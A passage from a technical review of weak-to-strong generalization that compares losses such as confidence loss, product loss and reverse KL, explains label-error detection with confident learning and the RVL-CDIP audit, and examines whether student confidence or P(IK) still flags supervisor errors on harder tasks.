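In the 2023 experiments, the loss helped most with the weakest supervisors, but on BoolQ it failed when the supervisor was weak. The 2023 student was GPT-4, whose own predictions may have been accurate enough to withstand the warm-up on poor labels.

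Recent work mostly treats the loss as a baseline and uses students of similar size. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) runs it with students of 7 and 8 billion parameters. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses a 1-billion-parameter supervisor to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. After training on HelpSteer3, a confidence-based method scored 71.9% on that dataset, against 79.3% for the strong ceiling. On two other preference datasets it scored 61.0% and 71.5%, against 61.0% and 73.5% for the ceiling.

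The gap nearly closes on the other datasets mainly because the ceiling drops. Even a model trained on correct labels has learned what counts as a good reply in one dataset. When it confidently contradicts a label from another source, the label may reflect different standards rather than an error.

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) found a related drawback. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't let outsiders change the loss, so the experiment approximated the confidence-boosting loss for GPT-4o-mini by including each training question twice, once with the weak supervisor's answer and once with the strong model's own. This improved accuracy, but the model picked up less of the style that the supervisor was meant to teach. Mixing in the student's own answers makes it less likely to copy the supervisor's mistakes, but also less likely to learn what the supervisor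 is meant to teach. If the supervisor stands in for a person with legitimate preferences, training should remove some of the student's disagreements with it.

### Other ways to discount a disputed label

Other losses also weaken the pull of a weak label, and several of them depend on how confident the student is. The pull on a yes/no item can be measured by how fast the loss changes with the student's log-odds. For cross-entropy with a fixed target, this rate is the student's probability minus the target. The table gives the pull for a weak label of 0.2. A positive number means the loss moves the student towards the supervisor's answer.

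| Student's probability of "correct" | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Confidence loss, $\alpha = 0.75$ | −0.25 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Product loss | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Reverse KL | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

Plain training pulls hardest on the most confident disagreements, which are the ones most worth keeping if the student's confidence means anything.

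The product loss, another method that Burns and colleagues tried, multiplies the student's and supervisor's probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives the same result as the Bayes rule for combining two independent, calibrated estimates. For example, a student probability of 0.9 and a weak label of 0.2 give a target of 0.69. But training applies the rule at every step, counting the same weak label again each time, so once the student has moved to 0.69, its next target is 0.36. Enough training would move the student to the supervisor's answer, however confident it was at first. In preliminary tests the product loss beat plain training on two language tasks but did much worse than the main loss.

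Reverse KL is the KL divergence with student and supervisor swapped, as in Mulgund and Pabbaraju's method. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary KL forces the student to match the supervisor's whole prediction, including its unreliable parts, while reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the supervisor's high-confidence answers. They also proved the same kind of link between misfit and gain, independently of Mulgund and Pabbaraju.

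The proposed explanation best fits tasks with many possible answers, but the experiments covered only choices between two replies. For two answers, the table suggests a simpler explanation, that reverse KL hardly changes a student that is already confident. This protection is also temporary, because the loss is smallest when the student matches the weak label exactly.

Yao and colleagues tested the idea on small models, with students no larger than GPT-2-XL and Pythia-1B, using two datasets of human preferences about harmless and helpful replies. Among the GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat ordinary KL in all 12 settings. Reverse cross-entropy, which is reverse KL plus a penalty on the student's uncertainty, matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12. Adding the confidence term from the 2023 loss gave a modest further gain on the harmlessness data, and the reverse version with this term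 consistently beat the ordinary version.

Lang and colleagues compared most of these losses on the same tasks. Their adaptive loss weights the student's answer separately for each item, based on the gap between a soft label and its hard version. Their Jensen–Shannon loss uses a symmetrical measure of distance, so there is no order to choose. The table shows the PGR for each loss.

| Loss | SciQ, GPT-2 | BoolQ, GPT-2 | CosmosQA, GPT-2 | SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B |
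|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Product loss | 0.59 | −0.16 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Adaptive loss | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Reverse KL | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Reverse KL is the only loss that beats plain training in every column, though sometimes by very little. The confidence loss and the product loss gain the most on SciQ, but both fall below the supervisor on BoolQ with GPT-2, as one would expect if they rely more on the student's predictions. The adaptive loss is the least reliable, beating plain training in only two of six columns. Lang and colleagues' method uses the student's own answer only where a trained classifier predicts that the student can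 answer correctly, and it beats all of these losses in every column.

EleutherAI tried two further variants. The first keeps the student's prediction as a probability instead of turning it into a hard answer, which amounts to penalising uncertainty. When the student gives its answer a probability of 0.55, this variant pushes it towards that answer by about 0.05, compared with 0.45 for the hard answer, so it mainly strengthens predictions the student is already fairly sure of. The second variant skips every item on which the student is confident, so that weak labels can't change its answers there. Neither variant was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy, and neither was a scheme in which the trained student relabels its own training data and a fresh copy is trained on the new labels.

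A more careful approach is to estimate how reliable each weak label is before deciding how much weight to give the student's prediction. The method from Wen and colleagues that consults the pretrained student first estimates how often the supervisor accepts right and wrong answers, based on factors such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the pretrained student agrees. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine each weak label with the student's prediction, falling back on that prediction where the supervisor looks unreliable. The student trains on these combined labels, and the process repeats with the trained student's predictions.

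The result depends on how good the student's predictions are before training. They were too weak to help on Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues found the same limit with a method that relied heavily on these predictions. The method carried over from chat preferences to maths but failed on coding, where the predictions were much worse.

### How often were the protected answers right?

The accuracies from these experiments put limits on how often the student was right when it disagreed. Suppose the student is more accurate than its supervisor. The precision of its disagreements is then lowest if the two share no errors at all, which gives

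$$\text{precision} \ge \frac{1 - a_w}{(1 - a_w) + (1 - a_s)}$$

where $a_w$ and $a_s$ are the accuracies of supervisor and student. If the student is less accurate than its supervisor, the same expression is an upper limit.

On SciQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, Lang and colleagues measured 64.7% accuracy for the supervisor and 82.2% for the student trained with the confidence loss. At least 66% of that student's disagreements with the supervisor on the test set were therefore supervisor errors, compared with at least 61% after plain training. The true figures are probably higher, since models usually share some errors. On BoolQ, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its supervisor, so at most 48% of its disagreements were supervisor errors, and using that student to correct the supervisor's labels would have added more errors than it removed.

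If the loss raises accuracy, that is therefore indirect evidence that the student is right in most of the added disagreements. Suppose the loss adds disagreements on a share $k$ of the items, and a fraction $q$ of these are supervisor errors. Accuracy then changes by $k(2q - 1)$, so it rises only if $q$ is above one half. In the invented example with 1,000 items, the loss added 66 disagreements and a net 34 correct answers, so 50 of the 66 were supervisor errors.

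But this evidence is about test items. On a training item, the loss may help even where the student's own answer is wrong, because resisting a bad label keeps the student from learning the pattern behind it and applying it to other questions. A gain on the test set therefore doesn't establish that the answers the student kept in training were right.

The figures are also averages over whole datasets. Burns and colleagues split agreement by whether the supervisor was right, but not by item difficulty. A student could be right in two-thirds of its disagreements with the supervisor on SciQ and still be wrong in most of those on the hardest questions, where the loss would reinforce its answers just as strongly.

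## When does the student learn the supervisor's mistakes instead of exposing them?

The confidence loss protects whatever answer the student holds when the warm-up ends, but the weak labels may already have changed that answer. Which disagreements survive training depends mainly on whether the student can predict the supervisor's errors. The student learns and repeats errors that follow a pattern it can recognise in the questions, but errors that look random to it tend to cancel out, so it continues to contradict them.

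### Overfitting within one pass through the data

Burns and colleagues found that students could learn how the supervisor tends to err after seeing each training item at most once, and then made the same errors on new questions. This differs from the usual form of overfitting, in which a model memorises individual examples over several epochs (passes through the data). With unlimited data, plain training should in theory end in perfect imitation of the supervisor and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero.

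The team measured the damage by comparing each finished student with its best version from any point in training, judged against the correct answers. The best version's PGR was about 5 percentage points higher on chat preferences and 15 points higher on language tasks. These figures may be slightly too high, because picking the best of many noisy measurements favours lucky ones.

Picking the best version requires correct answers, so the team also tried stopping training when the student scored best on the weak labels. On language tasks, this recovered only about 5 of the 15 points. When the gap between the models was large, the confidence loss cut the advantage of stopping by correct answers rather than weak labels from about 15 points to 5.

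There is a theoretical reason why accuracy rises before it falls. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting with plenty of data, the student fits every correctly labelled training item at some early point in training. In experiments in the same setting, the student's accuracy then often fell to the supervisor's level or below. Yao, Wang and colleagues saw a similar decline when they extended a simulated training run from 30 steps to 2,000. A student whose pretraining suited the task quickly overtook its supervisor and then lost its advantage, while a poorly prepared student never overtook it.

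*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports the opposite for image classification, where large networks with competitive accuracy did not benefit from early stopping even when many labels were wrong. The results probably differ because that paper studies intrinsically unpredictable labels, whereas a supervisor's errors come from a model, and another model can learn to predict them.

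More data doesn't reliably help either. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that a student can inherit a biased teacher's errors no matter how much data it has, and *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for weak training within one family of language-model theories. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds two regimes in its theoretical model, one where the student beats its supervisor only if the number of weak labels is neither too small nor too large, and another where a wide enough student gains from every extra label.

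### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested whether the pattern of errors matters. They trained linear classifiers on a mid-sized model's internal representation of the SciQ science questions. The supervisors used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student was barely more accurate than its supervisors, and it agreed with them far more often than they were right.

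The team then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels and flipped some at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. The student became much more accurate than these labels. In a third version, the team added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student ended up close to that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had largely removed the flips but kept the supervisor's own errors. Someone using this student to look for bad labels would have found mostly the random flips.

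Another experiment on the language tasks used full models to compare six equally accurate sets of labels. One set came from a real weak supervisor. For each of the other five, the team flipped labels either at random or on one type of question: the longest, the shortest, those where the strong ceiling was least confident, or those where it was most confidently correct. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students overfitted much faster to errors on the longest questions than to a real supervisor's errors. With random flips, they often kept improving throughout training.

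An invented example shows why the pattern of errors matters. Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no questions in ten groups of 100. All the questions in a group have the same true answer, and the student can't tell them apart, so it learns the most common label in each group. The supervisor mislabels 200 of the questions.

| | 20 errors in each group | 90 errors in each of two groups, 20 across the other eight |
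|---|---|---|
| Supervisor accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Student accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Labels the student contradicts | 200 | 40 |
| Contradicted labels that are wrong | 200 | 20 |
| Precision | 100% | 50% |
| Recall | 100% | 10% |

In the two bad groups, the student contradicts only the 20 correct labels. Its confidence there is about 0.9, because 90% of the labels in each group give the wrong answer. When the errors are spread evenly, its confidence is only 0.8, although it is always right. So a high-confidence disagreement in one dataset may be weaker evidence of a labelling error than a lower-confidence disagreement in another. The supervisor's overall accuracy doesn't show which situation applies, because the result depends on the error rate among items that the student treats alike.

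Other kinds of model show the same effect. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models still learned addition well when up to 80% of the training answers were random numbers of the right length. Models trained on model-generated answers did worse than those trained on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy.

*From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) trained classifiers on medical images labelled by BiomedCLIP, a model that links medical images to text. On PCAM, a set of tissue images, 27.2% of the labels were wrong and the classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.85. Classifiers trained with random errors at the same rate scored 0.09 to 0.11 higher. Random errors also did less harm on a skin-lesion dataset, but on chest X-rays with 15 classes they lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04 more than BiomedCLIP's errors did. One possible reason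 is that most findings are absent from most X-rays, so with random flips the false cases would outnumber the few real ones. Systematic errors are therefore not always worse for training than random ones, although they are still harder to detect.

In an extreme case, Burns and colleagues wrote the weak label into every question, so the student could copy it without learning a pattern. The student's advantage nearly vanished, but the confidence loss still helped on several tasks.

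### Why a student would reject a wrong label

In principle, a powerful student could fit every weak label, including the wrong ones. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains when it doesn't. A wrongly labelled item often has many correctly labelled neighbours, which are similar items such as paraphrases of the same sentence. If the student tends to give neighbours the same answer, it can only reproduce the wrong label by also getting the neighbours wrong, and it would then lose more agreement with the weak labels than it gained.

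Take the items that share a particular true answer. Let $\alpha$ be the share of these that the supervisor labels wrongly, and $d$ the share on which the student disagrees with the weak label. The expansion constant $c$ measures how well the correct labels reach the wrong ones. If $c = 0.8$, any sufficiently large set containing, say, 60% of the correctly labelled items must have neighbours among at least 48% of the wrongly labelled ones. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, the bound is

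$$\text{student's error} \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $c = 0.8$, the student's error is at most $d - 0.04$. If the student disagrees with 15% of the labels, at most 11% of its own answers are wrong, compared with 20% of the supervisor's. By the precision formula given earlier, at least 80% of its disagreements are then supervisor errors. Under this bound, the student also can't imitate the supervisor closely. It has to disagree with at least 12% of the labels, because with fewer disagreements it would keep more of the supervisor's errors than the bound allows.

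Whether the student learns the supervisor's mistakes depends on what the student can represent. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan give the example of a supervisor that labels a document positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only looks at which words occur can copy this rule exactly and learn nothing more. A student that uses a pretrained representation of whole sentences improves on the rule. Lang et al. also explain that weak supervision doesn't fit standard theories of label noise, which assume that labelling errors are random. This supervisor always gives the same document the same label.

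*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) argues that this theory covers only students that fail to fit the wrong labels. A large network can fit all of them and still do well on new items, which is called benign overfitting. In the paper's theory, the student repeats the errors that lie in the overlap between what the supervisor's main representations miss and what the student's main representations cover. Errors outside the student's main representations don't carry over to new items, however closely the student fitted them in training. A measure of this overlap, which can be computed without correct labels, tracked student performance across 8 datasets, 150 small transformers and 52 language models. It predicts how well a student will do overall with a given supervisor, but it doesn't locate individual errors.

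Benign overfitting can hide bad labels. A student may agree with every weak label it trained on, which makes the labels look perfect, and still answer new questions of the same kind correctly. This is consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that students corrected more supervisor errors on fresh items than on training items.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* shows that, for squared error and linear students, the student's error is exactly the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent, plus the error the student would make even with correct labels. In two cases from the paper, the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. These numbers would arise, for example, if the supervisor's error had one part of size 4 and another of size 1, and the student had an error of 2 even with correct labels. The student's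 error would be 1 + 2 = 3 if it could represent only the small part, and 4 + 2 = 6 if it could represent only the large part.

A less accurate supervisor may therefore be better to learn from than the most accurate one, if the student filters out its errors. Those errors are also easier to find. But, as with the two worlds described earlier, unlabelled data alone can't distinguish the two supervisors.

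### When the supervisor relies on a shortcut

Supervisors may be especially likely to make learnable errors when they rely on a spurious correlation, meaning a feature that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. For example, a model may recognise cows by the grass behind them and so misclassify a cow in a desert.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025; ICLR 2026) studies what a student learns from such a supervisor. Here, the minority group means the items that break the correlation. In the paper's theory, the student always beats its supervisor if it has enough weak labels and the minority group is equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data the supervisor labels. When the minority group's share differs between the two datasets, the student's gain shrinks with the square of the difference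 and can disappear, even with unlimited weak labels.

The experiments used pretrained image models on four datasets and trained only the final layer. One dataset, Waterbirds, links types of bird to backgrounds, and only a minority of its original training images (5%) break the link. When the supervisor's training data and the data it labelled were equally unbalanced, students beat the supervisor on all four datasets. Surprisingly, adding minority images to make the labelled data more balanced reduced the gain. This is probably because the supervisor's shortcut fails on the added images, so the student received more wrong labels that followed a clear pattern.

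To reduce the student's copying of the supervisor's mistakes, Liu and colleagues keep the items on which the student is most confident after the first round of training. They then retrain it on the weak labels for those items, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels than cross-entropy. This beat plain training in 67 of 70 comparisons, and the average relative gain in accuracy was 4% to 12%, depending on the dataset. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss on its own and found no improvement. Liu and colleagues found that selecting confident items mattered more than the loss when the supervisor was biased and the data it labelled was balanced.

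In that setting, the confident subset contained fewer minority items, so the student's confidence did carry information about where the supervisor's shortcut might fail. But the method uses this information to discard such items, which avoids some bad labels without identifying or correcting them. The discarded items might be a better place to look for the supervisor's errors.

### Detectors built on the same idea

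Researchers have long looked for labelling errors in datasets by checking where a model disagrees with the labels. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021.

1. Split the labelled data into several parts, called folds. For each fold, train a model on the other folds and let it predict the labels of the fold it hasn't seen. These are out-of-fold predictions.
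2. For each possible label, average the probability that the model gives to that label over all the items that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Flag an item if the model gives a different label a probability at or above that label's threshold. If more than one label passes, use the most probable one.

Here are eight invented items with yes/no labels.

| Item | Given label | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Result |
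|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | keep |
| B | yes | 0.90 | 0.10 | keep |
| C | yes | 0.45 | 0.55 | keep |
| D | yes | 0.30 | 0.70 | flag |
| E | no | 0.10 | 0.90 | keep |
| F | no | 0.20 | 0.80 | keep |
| G | no | 0.35 | 0.65 | keep |
| H | no | 0.95 | 0.05 | flag |

The four items labelled "yes" have an average "yes" probability of 0.65, and the four labelled "no" have an average "no" probability of 0.60. Item D has a "no" probability of 0.70, which is above 0.60, so the method flags it. Item C also leans towards "no", but its probability of 0.55 is below the threshold, so only a rule that flagged every disagreement would include it. Using each label's average as its threshold adjusts for a model that is generally less sure of one answer than the other.

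Two other methods use the same signal at different times. A 2020 method from Pleiss and colleagues averages the margin over the whole of training. The margin is the model's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other label. Suppose a mislabelled item has margins of −2, −1, 0 and 2 over four epochs. The model has learned the wrong label by the end, but the early margins keep the average negative, at −0.25. A 2022 method from Chong and colleagues fine-tunes a pretrained language model and ranks items by their loss. With cross-entropy, a label the model gives a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.0, and one it gives 0.9 has a loss of 0.1.

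When applied to weak labels, all three methods flag labels that the student does not readily learn, so they tend to miss mistakes that follow a learnable pattern. Out-of-fold predictions don't solve this, because the same supervisor labelled the other folds.

### The RVL-CDIP audit

About 10.5% of the labels in RVL-CDIP, a standard test for classifying scanned documents, are wrong, according to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026). The dataset contains 400,000 pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, in 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Its creators never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own and had seven annotators check every page, which took about two years.

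The errors follow patterns. Almost a third of the pages labelled "letter" were mislabelled, and 84% of those the team could move to another category were memos. The collection also contains placeholder pages with a notice that an image is not available online, most of them labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that the team trained on the original labels classified every such page in the test set as an advertisement, including the 11 labelled something else. A detector that relied on these classifiers would miss the wrong label on the other 43 pages and could flag only those 11, whose labels were also wrong.

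The team applied confident learning to the 40,000 test pages, using 11 models trained on the training pages. The annotators had found 11.8% of the test labels wrong, counting unresolved cases as errors.

| | Range across the 11 models |
|---|---|
| Error rate estimated by confident learning | 2.0–6.0% |
| Pages flagged | 2.2–6.6% |
| Precision of the flags | 40–57% |
| Recall of the flags | 10.5–22.8% |
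| Recall when flagging every disagreement | 23.5–38.4% |

LayoutLMv3, the model that matched the original labels most accurately, had the highest precision but found the fewest errors, as one would expect if it had learned the labelling habits best. By contrast, Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors. Those errors came from a small model's lack of ability, and a larger model can often avoid them. In RVL-CDIP, many of the errors came from unclear category boundaries, and a capable model can learn where the labellers drew them.

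Even so, the flags were useful. In a random sample of test pages, 11.8% would be mislabelled, so the flagged pages were three to five times as likely to be mislabelled as pages picked at random. Where a correct category existed, the model's prediction matched it on 67% to 89% of the flagged pages. The serious failures were in recall and in the error estimate, which could lead someone to think the dataset was two to six times cleaner than it was.

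Testing on unseen pages may also have given less protection than it seems. About 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. If the duplicate has the same wrong label, the model has in effect already seen the test page's error. Most pages also carry identification codes from the lawsuits, and models trained on the original labels relied on these codes mostly for pages with wrong labels. Anyone who uses out-of-fold predictions should therefore keep near-duplicates in the same fold and remove such codes first.

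The audit is limited as evidence about weak supervision because library staff, rather than a weak model, probably assigned the labels. The error rate also depends on Larson and Leach's own definitions, especially of letters and memos. They describe their conclusion that confident learning fails on systematic errors as a well-supported hypothesis from a single dataset.

### Which student to ask

These results suggest that different versions of the same student can reveal different errors.

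| Student | What it has learned from the supervisor | Errors it can still reveal | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with a prompt | nothing | systematic and random ones, if it knows the answer | those it would make itself |
| Stopped early | the easiest patterns | random ones and patterns that are slow to learn | patterns that are quick to learn |
| Out-of-fold | patterns in the other labels | errors that don't follow a pattern | errors that recur across folds |
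| Fully trained, on its own training items | patterns and perhaps individual labels | errors it can't fit | most others |

The pretrained student becomes more useful as models grow. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that prompting worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models a prompt with five correctly labelled examples rivalled fine-tuning on many tasks. Prompts with weakly labelled examples did worse, so even a few weak labels can affect the answers. The audit is another reason to include a model that hasn't learned from the labels. When Larson and Leach removed the identification codes, models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP became slightly more accurate, while every model that had trained on it became less accurate.

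Averaging the early-stopped student's margin over training avoids the need to choose when to stop. The out-of-fold student takes more compute because it requires several training runs.

Comparing two of these students may be more informative than using either alone. If the pretrained student rejects a weak label and the out-of-fold student accepts it, training on the supervisor's other labels has probably changed the answer. The out-of-fold student may have copied an error, or it may have learned something about the task that the prompt didn't convey. On RVL-CDIP, a pretrained model might call a page a memo while a trained one calls it a letter, and deciding which is right would require a written definition of a letter.

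## Does student confidence still separate the two kinds of error on hard items?

Very few experiments address this question directly. The closest published experiments measure how well a student predicts its own correctness over all items, how well calibrated it is on average, or how many of its errors it makes with high confidence. Most suggest that confidence becomes less informative as items get harder, though in several the harder items also differ in subject or format.

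### Keeping the student's answer only where it probably knows

The confidence loss protects the student's answer on every item, including those where the student is guessing. Lang and colleagues instead train the student to estimate which items it can answer, and protect its answers only on those.

1. Take a task with correct answers that isn't the target task. The main experiments used ARC, a set of school science questions.
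2. Have the student model answer each question, and mark each answer as right ("I know") or wrong ("I don't know").
3. Add a second output to the model and train it to predict this mark from the question alone. Its prediction is P(IK), the estimated probability that the model knows the answer.
4. Compute P(IK) for the questions of the target task. Where it is above 0.8, the training label is the student's own answer. Elsewhere it is the weak label, slightly smoothed.
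5. Train the model on these labels and on the ARC marks at the same time.

P(IK), from a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, differs from student confidence. A student can give "incorrect" a probability of 0.95 and still have a low P(IK) if it usually gets questions of that kind wrong. Student confidence comes with every prediction, but learning to predict P(IK) requires marked answers from at least one task.

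Step 4 smooths the labels only mildly, since each new label is 90% the weak label and 10% an average of the labels in the same batch, with more weight on items the model represents similarly. A yes/no label can flip only if the supervisor's probability was between about 0.44 and 0.56. Below the P(IK) threshold, the student therefore trains on almost exactly the supervisor's label, and the method corrects few errors on items that are hard for the student.

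In Lang and colleagues' examples from SciQ, the 14-billion-parameter student has a P(IK) of 99.6% on a question that offers "cancer" as the disease that follows when the cell cycle is no longer regulated, but only 12.7% on one that offers "respiratory sacs" as the name of the little sacs at the end of the bronchioles. The low-scoring examples all offer plausible wrong answers, which a weak supervisor might well accept. If it did, the selective method would leave the error in place.

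Even so, the method helped on every task. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with Qwen-14B as the student.

| Supervisor and task | Supervisor | Plain training | Selective method | PGR, plain | PGR, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 83.3 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 68.6 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 90.6 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
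| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 83.4 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 83.9 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The gain was 2.5 to 5.4 points over plain training and 0.1 to 2.4 points over the best rival loss in each column. The largest advantage over the rivals was on BoolQ with GPT-2.

Selection doesn't explain all of this, because the method also learned from correct ARC answers, which the rival losses didn't have. Lang and colleagues tested a variant that learned P(IK) from ARC but never used it to choose labels. With the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, this variant gained 1.9 of the full method's 2.5 points on SciQ, 1.7 of 2.5 on BoolQ and 0.9 of 2.5 on CosmosQA. Choosing and smoothing the labels added the remaining 0.6 to 1.6 points. They interpret that difference as evidence for selection, which is reasonable on CosmosQA but less clear on SciQ, where the difference could easily be chance.

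### P(IK) on harder tasks

A method like this is only useful if P(IK) works on tasks for which nobody has correct answers. Lang and colleagues therefore trained one P(IK) classifier on ARC alone and compared it, on five other tasks, with classifiers trained on each task's own questions. Winogrande, which tests commonsense understanding of ambiguous sentences, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, were much harder for Qwen-14B than the other three. The AUROC here is the chance that P(IK) ranks a question the student gets right above one it gets wrong.

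| Task | Trained on the same task | Trained only on ARC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.921 | 0.893 | 0.028 |
| BoolQ | 0.851 | 0.790 | 0.061 |
| CosmosQA | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.081 |
| Winograde | 0.734 | 0.636 | 0.099 |
| GSM8K | 0.693 | 0.477 | 0.215 |

Lang and colleagues conclude that P(IK) shows "a degree of generalization" across tasks and difficulties. That description fits the first three tasks but overstates the result on Winogrande. On GSM8K the ARC classifier is no better than guessing, so using it to select labels for maths problems would keep the student's answers on an arbitrary subset of questions, whether or not they were right. The ARC column is the relevant one for weak-to-strong training, and its results are worst where the student most needs help.

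The first column also falls on the two harder tasks, although those classifiers had trained on the very task they were tested on. Part of this decline is unavoidable. Suppose a student either knows the answer to a yes/no item or guesses blindly. If its accuracy is $a$, it gets a share $1-a$ of all items right by luck, and no estimate of its knowledge can tell these lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Even perfect self-knowledge then gives an AUROC of only

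$$1 - \frac{1-a}{2a}$$

which is 0.94 for a student that is 90% accurate, 0.73 at 65% and 0.59 at 55%. A low AUROC on hard items may therefore mean that the student knows little, and it may be quite aware of that. For finding supervisor errors the reason makes no difference, because a lucky guess that contradicts a wrong label looks the same as an unlucky guess that contradicts a right one.

These figures cover all items, and most of a student's right answers are on questions the supervisor also gets right. Nobody has reported how well P(IK) ranks only the items where the student and supervisor disagree.

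### Harder, or just different?

GSM8K is harder than ARC, but it also covers a different subject and requires several steps of calculation. Lang and colleagues' comparison can't show which of these differences made the classifier fail.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found the same failure with a different method. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The probes read the activations after the question and before the answer. The team trained them on trivia questions, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, and on simple sums, but on GSM8K they were near chance however much trivia they had trained on. Because they worked on the sums, arithmetic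 alone can't be the obstacle. A probe that reads a model before it begins a long calculation may have no way to foresee a slip in the middle.

Probes trained on the right kind of task do better. *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a 2026 study of probes on maths and coding tasks, reports AUROCs above 0.7 in most settings and above 0.8 in several, and its maths set includes competition problems. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes probes that predict, shortly after Qwen3-8B starts to reason, whether its final answer will be right. Their accuracy fell only modestly on the hardest maths problems. The trust scores in *Trust Functions*, which come from the supervisor's activations, kept an AUROC of 0.83 when moved from one maths dataset to a harder one but got worse when the task format changed. These results suggest that the change of task is the main reason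 for the GSM8K result.

Results on medical questions point the other way. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence can decide when it should look something up in the medical literature, keeping the subject fixed and raising the difficulty. On American licensing-exam questions, Qwen2.5-32B was 72.2% accurate, and its confidence predicted whether it was right with an AUROC of 0.78. On specialist questions, its accuracy was 14.8% and the AUROC was 0.51. The researchers then asked five larger and newer models to state their confidence in words on 200 questions from each set.

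| Model | Accuracy, exam | AUROC, exam | Accuracy, specialist | AUROC, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.87 | 57.5% | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.84 | 45.0% | 0.54 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.82 | 31.0% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.54 | 41.0% | 0.41 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.46 | 30.5% | 0.49 |

For three of the five models, confidence gave a useful signal on exam questions but nearly none on specialist ones. DeepSeek and Kimi showed little signal even on the exam questions. Those exam figures are rough, though. At 96% accuracy, DeepSeek got only eight of the 200 questions wrong, so chance alone could easily move its AUROC by 0.1.

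The number of answer options also rose from four to ten, which makes the comparison less clean. Lucky guesses don't explain the result for the newer models. With ten options and an accuracy of 30% or more, a model whose confidence perfectly separated known answers from guesses would reach at least 0.87. Lucky guesses explain more of the result for Qwen2.5-32B, whose accuracy was barely above the 10% expected from guessing, but even there perfect separation would reach about 0.68.

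Other ways of measuring confidence didn't help. When She and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and counted how many agreed, the AUROC was 0.52, because the model tended to give the same wrong answer every time. They also tried several corrections for confidence that has drifted out of calibration, and the best reached 0.507. This is expected, because a correction that only rescales confidence leaves the items in the same order and so can't improve the AUROC.

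The ranking held up better on coding tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at ranking the tasks they could solve above the ones they couldn't. A student like that could still help sort disagreements, as long as nobody treated its probabilities as accurate.

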